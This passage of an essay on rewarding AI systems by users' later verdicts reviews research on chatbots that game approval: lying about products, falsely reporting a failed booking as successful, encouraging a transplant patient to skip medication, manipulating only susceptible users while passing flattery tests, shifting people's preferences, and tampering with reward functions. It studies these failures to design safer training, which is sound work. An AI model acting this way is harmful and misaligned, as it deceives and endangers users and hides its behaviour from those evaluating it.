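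Harman's other main example is a couple who decide not to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant and later love the deaf adult their child has become. Harman acknowledges that the claim that they should have chosen the implant is controversial. The argument against the principle doesn't depend on that claim, because the teenager's case is enough.

Measuring how glad people are doesn't solve the problem either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. But if she has the child, she will be intensely glad, because she will find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be glad only in the milder way people are when they have been prudent. So a reward based on the strength of later approval would favour having the fifth child.

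Under RECONCILE, Ana is closer to someone thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. They know that service will make them tougher and more respectful of authority, traits they don't value now but will come to value. Harman thinks that expecting to be glad later is a bad reason to join, but admits this is less obvious than in the other cases. Ana might similarly come to value her patience and be glad of the year that taught it to her.

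Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually a sign that a choice was right. The exceptions are cases where something else explains the gladness, such as misleading evidence, attachment to a particular person, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. This is reassuring for someone making an ordinary decision, but less so for someone rewarding an AI for later gladness, because an AI that searches for whatever produces the most gladness is unusually likely to find the exceptions.

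Hindsight can also change how much suffering seems to matter. Harman discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which you may have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, you would choose the Sunday operation. But if you wake up on Sunday and can't remember whether you had the operation the day before, you will hope you did, because then the pain is over. Harman defends this preference as reasonable. If Ana feels the same way, she could judge a harsh treatment that ended months before her interview more favorably than a gentler one that is still going on.

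### What involuntary patients think afterwards

Researchers have asked people admitted to psychiatric hospitals against their will whether they later thought it was right. For *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009), researchers interviewed half of the patients within a week of admission and re-interviewed 51% of that group a year later. Of those who answered, 40% considered their original admission justified.

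The yearly verdicts therefore came from only about a quarter of the patients. We know roughly 10% of the whole group approved. If everyone the researchers didn't reach also approved, the share would be 85%, so the true figure could be almost anywhere between 10% and 85%.

Researchers lost fewer patients to follow-up in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016), which covers 10 European countries. They interviewed 1,353 people after three months, about two thirds of the sample, and 62.6% approved of their admission. The figure for the whole sample would be 42% if everyone they didn't interview disapproved, and 75% if everyone approved. This doesn't show that attitudes improved since the earlier study, because the two studies covered different countries and followed patients for different lengths of time. Across 11 European countries,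 approval ranged from 39% to 71% after one month and from 46% to 86% after three months.

More than a third of the patients interviewed after three months still disapproved, which is evidence that an intervention doesn't always lead people to approve of it. Experience can also make people more critical. *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services* (2018), a web survey in Japan, found that the 45 respondents who had been admitted involuntarily on the order of a prefectural governor had a less favourable opinion of that scheme than respondents who had never been admitted involuntarily. However, these hospitals weren't optimized for approval, so the figures don't show how much approval a system trained to maximize it could produce.

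We also can't tell from the figures whether the admissions were right. *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) found only limited health and social gains, on average, over the following year. Some patients may approve because they have recovered their judgement, and others because they have got used to what happened or don't want to criticize the staff. About 11% of those interviewed in the 10-country study were still in hospital at the time.

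The verdicts do seem to reflect how the hospitals treated people. In the same study, 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. Katsakou and colleagues looked at patients' reasons and found that some patients were ambivalent. They believed they had needed treatment and that being in hospital had prevented further harm, but thought a shorter stay or help in the community might have been enough. A yes-or-no question about whether admission was right would miss this ambivalence, because the answer depends on what the patient compares admission with.

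The 2009 study also linked higher satisfaction with treatment in the first week to a more positive view a year later. This is only a correlation, but if a good first week does improve the later view, an AI could earn reward by making that week pleasant. TREAT would then be at a disadvantage because its unpleasant part comes first.

### Ana's verdicts a year later

Suppose Ana scores the AI's choice from 0 to 10 after a year, again with invented numbers:

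| Option | Ana's verdict a year later | Suffering over the year |
|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 8 | 20 |
| MASK | 4 | 60 |
| RECONCILE | 9 | 80 |
| WAIT | 3 | 90 |

Ana's later self would reject MASK, because she remembers the pain that her face didn't show. But an AI that maximizes her later verdict will choose RECONCILE, which leaves her with four times as much suffering as TREAT. Each verdict in the table comes from Ana as that option has changed her, and RECONCILE persuades her to be satisfied with less.

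A long delay also gives the AI some opportunity for signal tampering. Chwang discusses Van De Veer's worry that lightning might strike someone before they can consent. Patients also move away or stop answering messages, which affects the reward if the designers average only the verdicts they receive. Suppose the AI gives MASK to 100 patients, half of whom would score it 7 and half 1. The average would be 4, but if the AI pesters the unhappy half until they stop replying, the average rises to 7 without anyone being better off. Counting each missing verdict as a zero would remove that incentive, but it would give the AI a reason to hound patients who want to be left alone.

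### Correcting for the AI's influence

The most direct repair is to discount approval that comes from the AI changing how Ana judges a given amount of suffering. Approval that TREAT earns by relieving her pain would still count. Her scores for the other options give a rough idea of how she would judge without that change. She scores a year with 60 points of suffering at 4 and a year with 90 at 3, so she would probably score RECONCILE's year, with 80, at about 3.3. She gives it 9, which suggests that the AI's persuasion added about 5.7 points. Without those points, RECONCILE scores well below TREAT.

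The same correction would throw out Diana's approval of her AI personal trainer, since that too comes from a changed outlook. This would be a serious loss for some products, because Carroll and colleagues point out that good influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The designers could follow Chwang and keep the approval that people reach through their own reasoning. But then a person or model has to decide which conversations qualify, and training will favour whatever persuasion passes that check. Letting the earlier Ana judge instead would avoid that decision but has other problems.

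The designers could also ask more than one later self. Asking Ana again after two years and after five would show whether her enthusiasm wears off, but if RECONCILE's effect lasts, she will still be persuaded each time she answers. If her answers differ, the designers have to choose between them. Chwang reports Joel Feinberg's suggestion that a person's most voluntary decision should count, and that in a tie the earlier decision should perhaps take precedence. Chwang doubts that this always works, and imagines a creature who loves his red hat but, during the only five lucid minutes of his life, forbids anyone to let him wear it again.

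It would be more useful to ask Anas who had lived through different options. Suppose each of them scored all four, with each row showing one Ana's opinions:

| Ana after a year of | TREAT | MASK | RECONCILE | WAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| MASK | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| RECONCILE | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| WAIT | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

TREAT now has the highest average, at 7.25, compared with 3.5 for RECONCILE. But the AI could change the result by inventing options, because each new option adds a judge. If it offered five versions of RECONCILE that differed only in wording, five of the eight Anas would be persuaded ones, and RECONCILE would win by 6.25 to 6.1. Using each option's lowest score would prevent this, because repeating a judge doesn't change the minimum. But then the AI could defeat TREAT by finding a single option that left Ana hating doctors.

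Harman considers a related principle, that someone should act if, whether or not she does, she would later prefer to have acted. This supports TREAT over WAIT, since Ana would prefer treatment whether she was treated or waited. It doesn't settle the choice between TREAT and RECONCILE, because Ana would prefer TREAT if treated and RECONCILE if persuaded. Harman leaves open whether the principle is true, because people might have reasonable aversions that make them regret the right choice.

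Only one of these later Anas will ever exist. The designers would have to either simulate the others, and so lose the main advantage of asking a later self, or ask real patients who received the other options. Real patients are harder for the AI to influence, especially if it never meets them, but they can only say how things went for people like Ana.

The designers could also require that someone tell Ana, before she gives her verdict, exactly how the AI persuaded her. With these numbers, TREAT wins if disclosure lowers her score for RECONCILE by more than one point. Learning that her pain was treatable and that the AI had told her it was normal could easily do that. Disclosure would also bring the reward closer to Carter's condition, which allows for people who would consent if they received a relevant piece of information. The account should come from a record that the AI can't edit, so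 that the AI doesn't control what Ana is told before she judges it.

Disclosure, like a briefing, works best when the approval depends on a false belief. It helps less when the person's feelings or preferences have changed. Alice might read a full account of how her assistant soothed her and reply that she is much happier now. The player in the cooking game could watch the robot block the plates and still come to prefer onions. If a year of practice has made Ana indifferent to her pain, she may still give the AI a 9 after hearing everything it did.

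## Experiments with hindsight and user approval

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate what would happen after a conversation and show the result to a judge, who only then gives feedback. This method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, avoids the long wait for a hindsight verdict. Their study is probably the most direct test so far of whether hindsight stops a chatbot from gaming people's approval.

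### Foresight and hindsight values

In ordinary RLHF, people rate a conversation before they have acted on it. If a shopping chatbot recommends a television, the customer's rating depends partly on how good they expect the television to be, and they got that expectation from the chatbot. Liang and colleagues call what the customer expects at this point the foresight value:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

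Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $b$ is what they believe about the world in that state of mind, $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $\theta$ is their preferences. $EU$ is the utility they would get on average if the world really were in state $s$ and they acted as someone in state of mind $z$ would. The hindsight value replaces the customer's beliefs with those of a simulator:

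$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

where $P$ is the simulator's estimate of the world and $w$ is the information it relies on. The customer's state of mind $z$ stays in the formula because it still determines what they buy.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. Buying the cheapest suitable set would be worth 1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable set is worth -1. If the chatbot lies about the resolution, the customer expects 1 and gets -1. If it tells the truth, the customer expects 0 and gets 0. A reward based on foresight therefore favors the lie, and one based on hindsight favors the truth.

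If the simulator's prompt included the conversation, the chatbot could still mislead it into predicting a happy customer by making a confident false claim about the resolution. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out, so that the prompt includes what the customer bought but not what the chatbot said about it. The simulator's predictions may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't make them worse by lying.

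This removes one incentive, but the chatbot still influences what the customer buys, so if the simulator overrates a certain brand, the chatbot can earn reward by recommending it. In Ana's case, a simulator might predict that MASK leaves her with 15 points of suffering when it actually leaves her with 60. The AI would then recommend MASK over TREAT, which leaves her with 20, without having deceived anyone. The judge in this method sees the conversation as well as the simulated outcome, so flattery could still make the verdict more favorable.

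Liang and colleagues also prove that a longer simulation brings the judge's verdict closer to the ideal one. If rewards at each step range over $\bar{r} - \underline{r}$ and each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then after $N$ steps of hindsight the comparison between two options is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

Suppose each step is a week in Ana's life, worth between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. With four weeks of hindsight, the comparison could be off by up to 15.5 of a possible 20 points. With 52 weeks, it could be off by up to about 1.3 points. Ordinary RLHF is the case with no hindsight.

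The proof assumes that the judge's preferences $\theta$ stay fixed, so it covers a chatbot that misleads people about what they will get, but not one that changes what they want.

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings, where a chatbot helps people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. The customer has three options and one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Each option has a price and eight features, though the chatbot may lack information about a feature. The chatbot can see all the available information, but the customer has to ask for it.

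The researchers score the customer's choice by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores -1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price of the one the customer bought. Someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores about 0.77.

The researchers had a large language model play the customers, simulate the outcomes and give the feedback. The model compared the chatbots of two imaginary stores, either right after the conversations or after being shown how the purchase turned out. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models. In most experiments, the model giving feedback had only "partial hindsight", meaning it was shown the outcome for the item the customer bought but not for the ones they passed over.

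With immediate feedback, one small model received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, while true utility was -0.71. The customers were almost perfectly satisfied, though most had bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With partial hindsight, the rating fell to 0.41 but true utility rose to 0.18. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, true utility still reached 0.12. This suggests that a fairly poor simulator can be good enough to discourage lying.

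Immediate feedback did more damage when the chatbot kept producing new replies for a reward model to score than when it learned from a fixed set of comparisons, which resulted in a true utility of -0.51. The difference fits the idea that stronger optimization exploits a flawed reward more fully, but the two training methods also differ in other ways.

Partial hindsight can miss a false claim about an option the user didn't choose. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs $950, option B has them and costs $770, and the chatbot has no information about the racks on option C. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight says that only option A meets the requirement. The customer buys it and finds that the racks are adjustable, but doesn't learn from the purchase that option B also has them and costs $180 less.

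### The study with 200 participants

The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online, 100 for each chatbot. Each participant got a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

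| Measure | RLHF with immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are nearly the same, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. The other three measures clearly favor the chatbot trained with hindsight. Its immediate ratings also correlated with true utility, which means that people who talked to this more honest chatbot could tell fairly well whether it had helped them. The RLHF chatbot's immediate ratings did not correlate with true utility.

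These differences are large and come from real people. However, half of the participants finished in under five minutes, and nobody spent their own money or lived with a disappointing television. Participants also received the same kind of new information that was used to train the hindsight chatbot, which gave that chatbot an advantage on the second rating. The result for true utility is more convincing because that measure also depends on the price.

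A more important limit is that the researchers fixed each participant's requirement in advance. The chatbot could mislead people about whether a television had 8K resolution, but it couldn't persuade them that they didn't need 8K. Real sales assistants often talk customers out of a requirement. If that works, the customer buys a cheaper 4K set, learns afterwards that it is 4K, and is still happy with the service. The customer's hindsight rating would be high whether this was good advice or a sales trick.

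RECONCILE works similarly. If Ana's requirement is "less pain" and nobody can change it, a simulated year with 80 points of suffering will look bad to any judge. The experiment is good evidence that hindsight would protect her from false promises about a treatment, but it provides no evidence about whether hindsight would protect her from an AI that talks her out of wanting treatment.

### How Claude users rate conversations they act on

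An AI has opportunities to change what people believe and value in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower the user: the AI might confirm false beliefs, the user might let the AI make value judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person, or the user might let the AI decide their actions, for instance by sending a message exactly as the AI wrote it.

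Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Most conversations with this potential involved no confirmed harm, so the researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations, and signs that users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values in about 2 of every 10,000.

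To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of positive ratings in each group with the share overall:

| What the AI distorted | Conversations with the potential for it | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
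| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The first column shows the familiar problem with immediate approval. The second is more useful for judging hindsight, because these users had often acted on the AI's advice. People who had sent the AI's messages to a partner or relative often regretted it immediately. Some said the message didn't sound like them, and some got blocked or made a conflict worse. They could see what had gone wrong and connect it with the AI's advice.

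People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them. Some came to believe that the police or intelligence services were watching them. They ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, but most expressed no regret. The belief that caused these consequences also determined how the person understood them. Someone convinced of a conspiracy, for example, can easily see a broken friendship as further proof of it.

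The same could happen to Ana. If the AI convinces her that her pain is normal, each painful day will seem normal too, and she will go through the year without learning that a doctor could have treated it. The television buyers had an advantage over her because someone told them whether the product met their requirement.

Part of the split in the ratings may come from how the researchers defined the groups. They counted a user's expression of regret as one sign that an action or value judgement had gone wrong, and users who regret a conversation are more likely to give it a thumbs down. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that hindsight corrects bad advice in general. The high ratings among people with false beliefs don't have this problem, so that discouraging result is more solid.

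The ratings have other limits. Anthropic notes in its summary that people tend to rate conversations that stand out, so the sample probably contains too many very good and very bad ones. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they missed any regret that a user felt later and never mentioned to Claude. The classifier, a Claude model, came within one level of the human label more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels.

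In the same study, a preference model sometimes favored disempowering replies. To test this, the researchers generated 3,600 conversations designed to elicit such replies, kept the 360 that did so most reliably, and sampled 32 replies to each. The share of disempowering replies among those the preference model picked did not change substantially as it picked from more candidates.

So although users apparently liked such replies, this preference model neither favored nor penalized them. The prompts were artificial, and the grader was noisy. It sometimes passed a reply only because it included a phrase like "but you know best", which a model could easily learn to add. The researchers recommend that future preference training account for long-term outcomes.

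### Training on feedback from susceptible users

The Claude ratings don't show what would happen if a company trained a model on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on feedback from simulated users. They started with a small, safety-trained model. In each round they collected conversations, had language models rate them as users would, and trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst.

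The experiments used four settings, in which users talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking, asked for advice on a risky choice, or discussed politics. When all users gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in every setting. For example, the chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed.

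The setting with risky choices is a small test of hindsight, because the user acts on the advice and then comes back. One simulated user had had an organ transplant and was wondering whether to skip a day of the medication that prevents rejection. The chatbot encouraged it, and the user skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful. Williams and colleagues had set up these simulated users to enjoy the harmful choice, which could raise their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The user would presumably judge the advice very differently if their body later rejected the organ, so hindsight feedback collected too early can reward harmful advice.

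In another version of the personal-problems setting, only 2% of users were susceptible. The chatbot could read notes on each user's history, and it learned to behave harmfully with the susceptible users and well with the other 98%. In one demonstration, a man wrote that he had been shouting at his kitchen staff and snapping at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot praised him for admitting the harm and offered to help him find the causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model scored the same as before training.

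The same thing could happen with hindsight verdicts. Suppose an AI looks after 100 patients, two of whom are as easy to persuade as Ana. All 100 would later give TREAT an 8. Those two would give RECONCILE a 9, and the others would give it a 2. Treating everyone earns an average of 8, and reconciling everyone earns 2.14. Reconciling only those two and treating the rest earns 8.02. The developers would hardly notice such a small gain, but two people would have 80 points of suffering instead of 20.

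The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers decided who was susceptible and put clear clues in the notes. When the clues were subtler, the chatbot had somewhat more trouble telling users apart. Training also looked only one or two turns ahead, because the method became unstable over longer conversations. The 2% figure therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to target a group that small, but it is not an estimate of how many real people would be affected.

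### Delayed feedback in 2026

Several researchers now want to reward chatbots for how things later turn out for users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose an optional mode that trains for outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. They explain that such training is rare because companies have to follow up with users to measure these outcomes, a single result after several weeks gives little evidence of which reply caused it, and subscriptions and usage fees reward continued use.

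*Constructive Alignment* proposes judging a whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end. This would count later regret, but it would also count approval that the AI itself had produced.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected real delayed ratings. Their browser extension prompted people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then to rate it again when an email on a similar subject suggested they had acted on it. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their rating of the chatbot's trustworthiness in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it no longer existed.

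The drop in trust is statistically significant on its own ($p = 0.045$), but the researchers tested five qualities. If the tests were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one such result even if nothing had changed. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework. The repeated surveys also affected the answers, since one participant said the surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

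Regret may also be too weak a signal to train on. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared two kinds of personalized chatbot with an ordinary one over several sessions. Neither kind significantly affected people's regret about their decisions or about what they had shared. A developer rewarding low regret would have had little reason to choose one chatbot over another.

None of these studies trained a model on people's own delayed judgments. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, which used a mental health chatbot called Ash. They trained a model on real conversations to predict 39 things a user might do next, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or coming back within a few days. They then rewarded the chatbot for replies that scored well on a weighted mix of these predictions. In a live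 trial, the resulting chatbot brought more users back.

Whether users return is a delayed signal, but only a rough substitute for their verdict, since they may return because the chatbot helps them or because they have come to depend on it. Zhu and colleagues say they could not use a depression questionnaire at this scale because filling it in is a burden and too many people drop out. They also found it hard to train on returns alone. The predicted chance of a return hardly differed between possible replies, and rewarding it alone improved predicted returns less than half as much as rewarding the mix did.

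Their tests of narrower rewards, on simulated users, closely resemble Ana's case. When they rewarded the chatbot for users' agreement, the share of exchanges with signs of distress fell by 1.8 percentage points. But users' messages became almost three words shorter on average, and the researchers concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better, as with MASK. When they rewarded signs of therapeutic progress instead, users showed more insight and wrote longer messages but also expressed more distress, much as TREAT makes Ana look worse in the first week.

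### Which failures hindsight fixes

Hindsight works best against signal tampering such as MASK, but the judge also has to see what Ana could have had instead. If the record shows that MASK reduced her pain from 90 points to 60 but omits that treatment would have reduced it to 20, the AI is in the same position as the dishwasher seller. The designers could require the simulator to show all four options, which is close to what Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight.

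Estimation error remains, and simulated hindsight adds a new source of it. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), an AI trained on simulated users collected more reward over ten turns than the alternatives, but the simulator used for training also assigned the reward. The researchers describe the simulator as useful for training but not an oracle.

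Zhu and colleagues checked their predictor of whether users would return against 16 live experiments. When the predictor and an experiment both showed a significant change, the predicted direction was correct 86% of the time. But one training method later produced a chatbot that mostly repeated a single filler word, and the predictor gave it a high score. Past accuracy offers little protection once training produces conversations unlike any in the predictor's data. Waiting for real verdicts would avoid this problem, but it would mean long delays and missing answers.

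A well-informed later verdict seems clearly a better standard than immediate approval. The television buyers cared about the television, and their second rating more closely reflected its quality. How much better the later verdict is depends on when someone asks for it. A verdict after one week would reflect the worst of Ana's treatment and none of the benefit, and the transplant patient gave a verdict before any of the harm occurred.

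Hindsight only partly stops an AI from gaining reward by influencing its judge. It removes the reward for false promises about anything the judge will later see. The AI can still be rewarded for creating a false belief that the judge keeps after seeing the consequences, as the Claude ratings suggest, or for changing what the person wants, which Liang and colleagues ruled out by fixing the requirements. RECONCILE does both. The designers could copy Liang and colleagues' experiment by recording Ana's wish for less pain before the AI first talks to her, and judging the simulated year by that wish. RECONCILE would then lose, but Ana's later self would no longer be the judge.

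## Judgement by an earlier or uninfluenced self

If the designers record Ana's wishes before the AI first talks to her, the earlier Ana becomes the judge. The AI then gains nothing by changing her mind, because her scores are already recorded. But the earlier Ana hasn't lived through any of the options, and she may be frightened or wrong. The designers could instead ask what Ana would think by now if the AI had left her alone. This uninfluenced self has had time to learn without the AI being able to persuade her. But she never exists if the AI acts, so the designers have to predict what she would think.

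### Three objectives and what they do to Bob

Carroll and colleagues compare three objectives of this kind. Initial reward scores every step by the person's cognitive state at the start, $\theta_0$:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

A developer does roughly this by learning someone's preferences once and then training a chatbot on long simulated conversations scored by that fixed record.

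If Bob starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone no matter how far ahead it plans, which is a better result than under real-time or final reward. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his views, the AI never stops showing him conspiracy content.

Natural shifts reward lets the judge change, but only in the way the person would have changed without the AI:

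$$U_{\text{NS}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. At each step, the formula takes every cognitive state the person might have been in by then without the AI, and weights each state's score by the probability of that state. The formula uses this policy only to pick the judge, though the policy can also be a baseline for measuring how much the AI has helped.

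Bob returns to his natural state whenever the AI leaves him alone. So if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, his starting self judges the first step and his natural self judges every later step. The AI shows him the content once and then stops.

The last of the three goes back to real-time reward, $U_{\text{RT}}$, which scores each step by the person's actual state at the time, but restricts what the AI may do:

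$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{\text{RT}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The AI can please the person in any way that lets their views develop exactly as they would have without it. Conspiracy content either changes Bob or stops him from changing back, so the AI can't show it to him, whatever his views are at the start.

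This constraint gives the most protection, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. An assistant that may not change people's views also can't teach them anything. The other two objectives share this problem to some extent, as the example of Diana, the woman scrolling on her couch, shows. If she is tired at the start, then under all three objectives the AI trainer should leave her there, because she would become someone who is glad of a nudge only if she got one.

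### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues use "reward lock-in" to mean keeping a person unnaturally in one way of evaluating things. They adapt the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society.

Suppose the designers recorded Bob's views while he was a conspiracy theorist, but he later stops believing the theories by chance and wants the content to stop. Under initial reward, his new opinion doesn't affect the AI's score, and the AI scores highest by making him a conspiracy theorist again. Similarly, if a user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers recorded their preferences, a therapy chatbot could encourage those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

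The AI can also prevent a change before it starts. In the cooking game, suppose the player begins by caring only about delivering plates and walks past the onions. Carrying one to the pot on the way back would take almost no effort and help the team's score. But delivering a single onion would move the player halfway to caring only about onions, and they would then deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximizes the player's initial reward therefore has a reason to block them from the onions.

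Updating the record from time to time helps people who change their minds in spite of the AI, but not those whom the AI has kept from changing theirs. If the designers ask Bob again after a year of conspiracy content, he will ask for more of it.

People sometimes want lock-in. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, and an assistant maximizing initial reward would do so. Whether this is good for her depends on whether her earlier or later preference is right, and the objective simply assumes that the earlier one is.

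### Derek the poet

An AI judged by a person's fixed earlier self can still have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, a would-be poet adapted from Parfit's work, whose AI assistant could motivate him to take up a life he would hate.

As a poet, Derek scores each step at -10. Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each step of poetry at 10 and each step without it at 0 (both numbers are invented). Over 20 steps as a poet, the total is 200 by the ambitious Derek's scores and -200 by the poet's. An AI that maximizes initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one. It would do the same if the poet scored each step at -1,000, because its objective doesn't include the poet's scores.

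The natural shifts reward has the same result. Without the AI, Derek would never try poetry, so he would never lose his ambition. His uninfluenced self, who judges every step, therefore always wants him to be a poet. The AI can't corrupt this self's judgement, but he also never learns what he could have learned only through the AI's action.

The same problem can arise with online news. Readers who have never been disappointed by clickbait rate it highly, but become disillusioned after seeing a lot of it. If the AI would otherwise have shown them ordinary news, their uninfluenced selves would still trust clickbait. Both initial reward and natural shifts reward then favor continuing to show clickbait to readers who have come to dislike it.

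Another example involves distress. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. His initial self scores that result at 0, up from -1. The anxious Charlie, who still misses his target, scores it at -5. If the initial self's scores determined the reward, an AI meant to relieve suffering would be rewarded for creating anxiety.

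Under the constrained objective, the assistant avoids making Derek a poet because that would change his views. Carroll and colleagues consider this the desirable outcome, but it isn't obviously right. If Derek knows that poetry won't make him happy and wants it anyway, an assistant that refuses to help overrides what he cares about most. A sensible friend would probably help him try it and let him stop. None of the three objectives leads to this, because Derek keeps writing under the first two and never starts under the third.

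### Hibbard's present judges

Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to value human happiness, later arrived at a version of initial reward. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) first considers an AI that predicts a possible future and asks a model of each person, as they would be in that future, to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. Hibbard points out that such an AI would have a motive to modify people so that they gave higher ratings. His remedy is to replace the judge:

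$$u_d(z')\big(h_d(z')\big) \quad \text{becomes} \quad u_d(z_0)\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

In both expressions, $h_d(z')$ is what happens to person $d$ in the predicted future $z'$. The left expression has the person rate it as they would be in that future, while the right has them rate it as they are now, in the present state $z_0$. Making the future person more lenient therefore can't improve the rating on the right.

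The design has two stages. In the first, a system watches people for a set period and builds a model of them, but takes no actions. Separate, simpler assistants each talk with one person during this time. In the second stage, another system acts in the world and uses the model to predict how people would judge the results. It lets each modelled person explore an interactive visualization of the future and then asks for a numerical rating. Only the judgements of people alive at the start count, so the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

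The visualization covers only a short period at the end of the predicted future. If present Ana visited the end of a year of RECONCILE, she would meet a contented woman who says she no longer minds, and would see little of the pain in between. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) accepts that visualizing a future is less accurate than living through it, but expects that people on average would still give low values to catastrophes.

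In the same book, Hibbard writes that it would be a catastrophe for AI to run the world "to serve our old values", and asks whether anyone today would want to be governed by the prejudices of past centuries. The AI should therefore relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. Each decision uses only the values people hold at that moment, so the AI has no reason to influence the values it will learn next. But if it does change people's values, by accident or because people wanted the change at the time, it will learn the changed values at the next update.

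Derek's case also remains a problem, since present people may approve of futures that change them for the worse. Hibbard later compared this design with the ideas of the AI researcher Stuart Russell in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), where he called it "an interesting question" how people today would value futures in which their values had changed.

### Learning from a source the AI can't steer

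Tom Everitt and colleagues used a similar idea in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* against a different danger, that an AI might be able to rewrite the program that computes its reward. Under a method called current reward function optimization, the AI scores every predicted future by the reward function it has now, including futures in which it has rewritten that function. Rewriting the function to give reward for nothing therefore doesn't raise the score.

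Judging by an earlier version works better for a program than for a person. A reward program doesn't improve if left alone, so freezing it loses little beyond the chance to correct its mistakes, whereas freezing Ana's opinions means ignoring everything she learns afterwards.

If the AI is to keep learning what Ana wants, the designers need a learning process that it can't steer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two requirements. A process is unriggable if the AI can't change what the process will conclude on average. It is uninfluenceable if its conclusion depends only on facts outside the AI's control.

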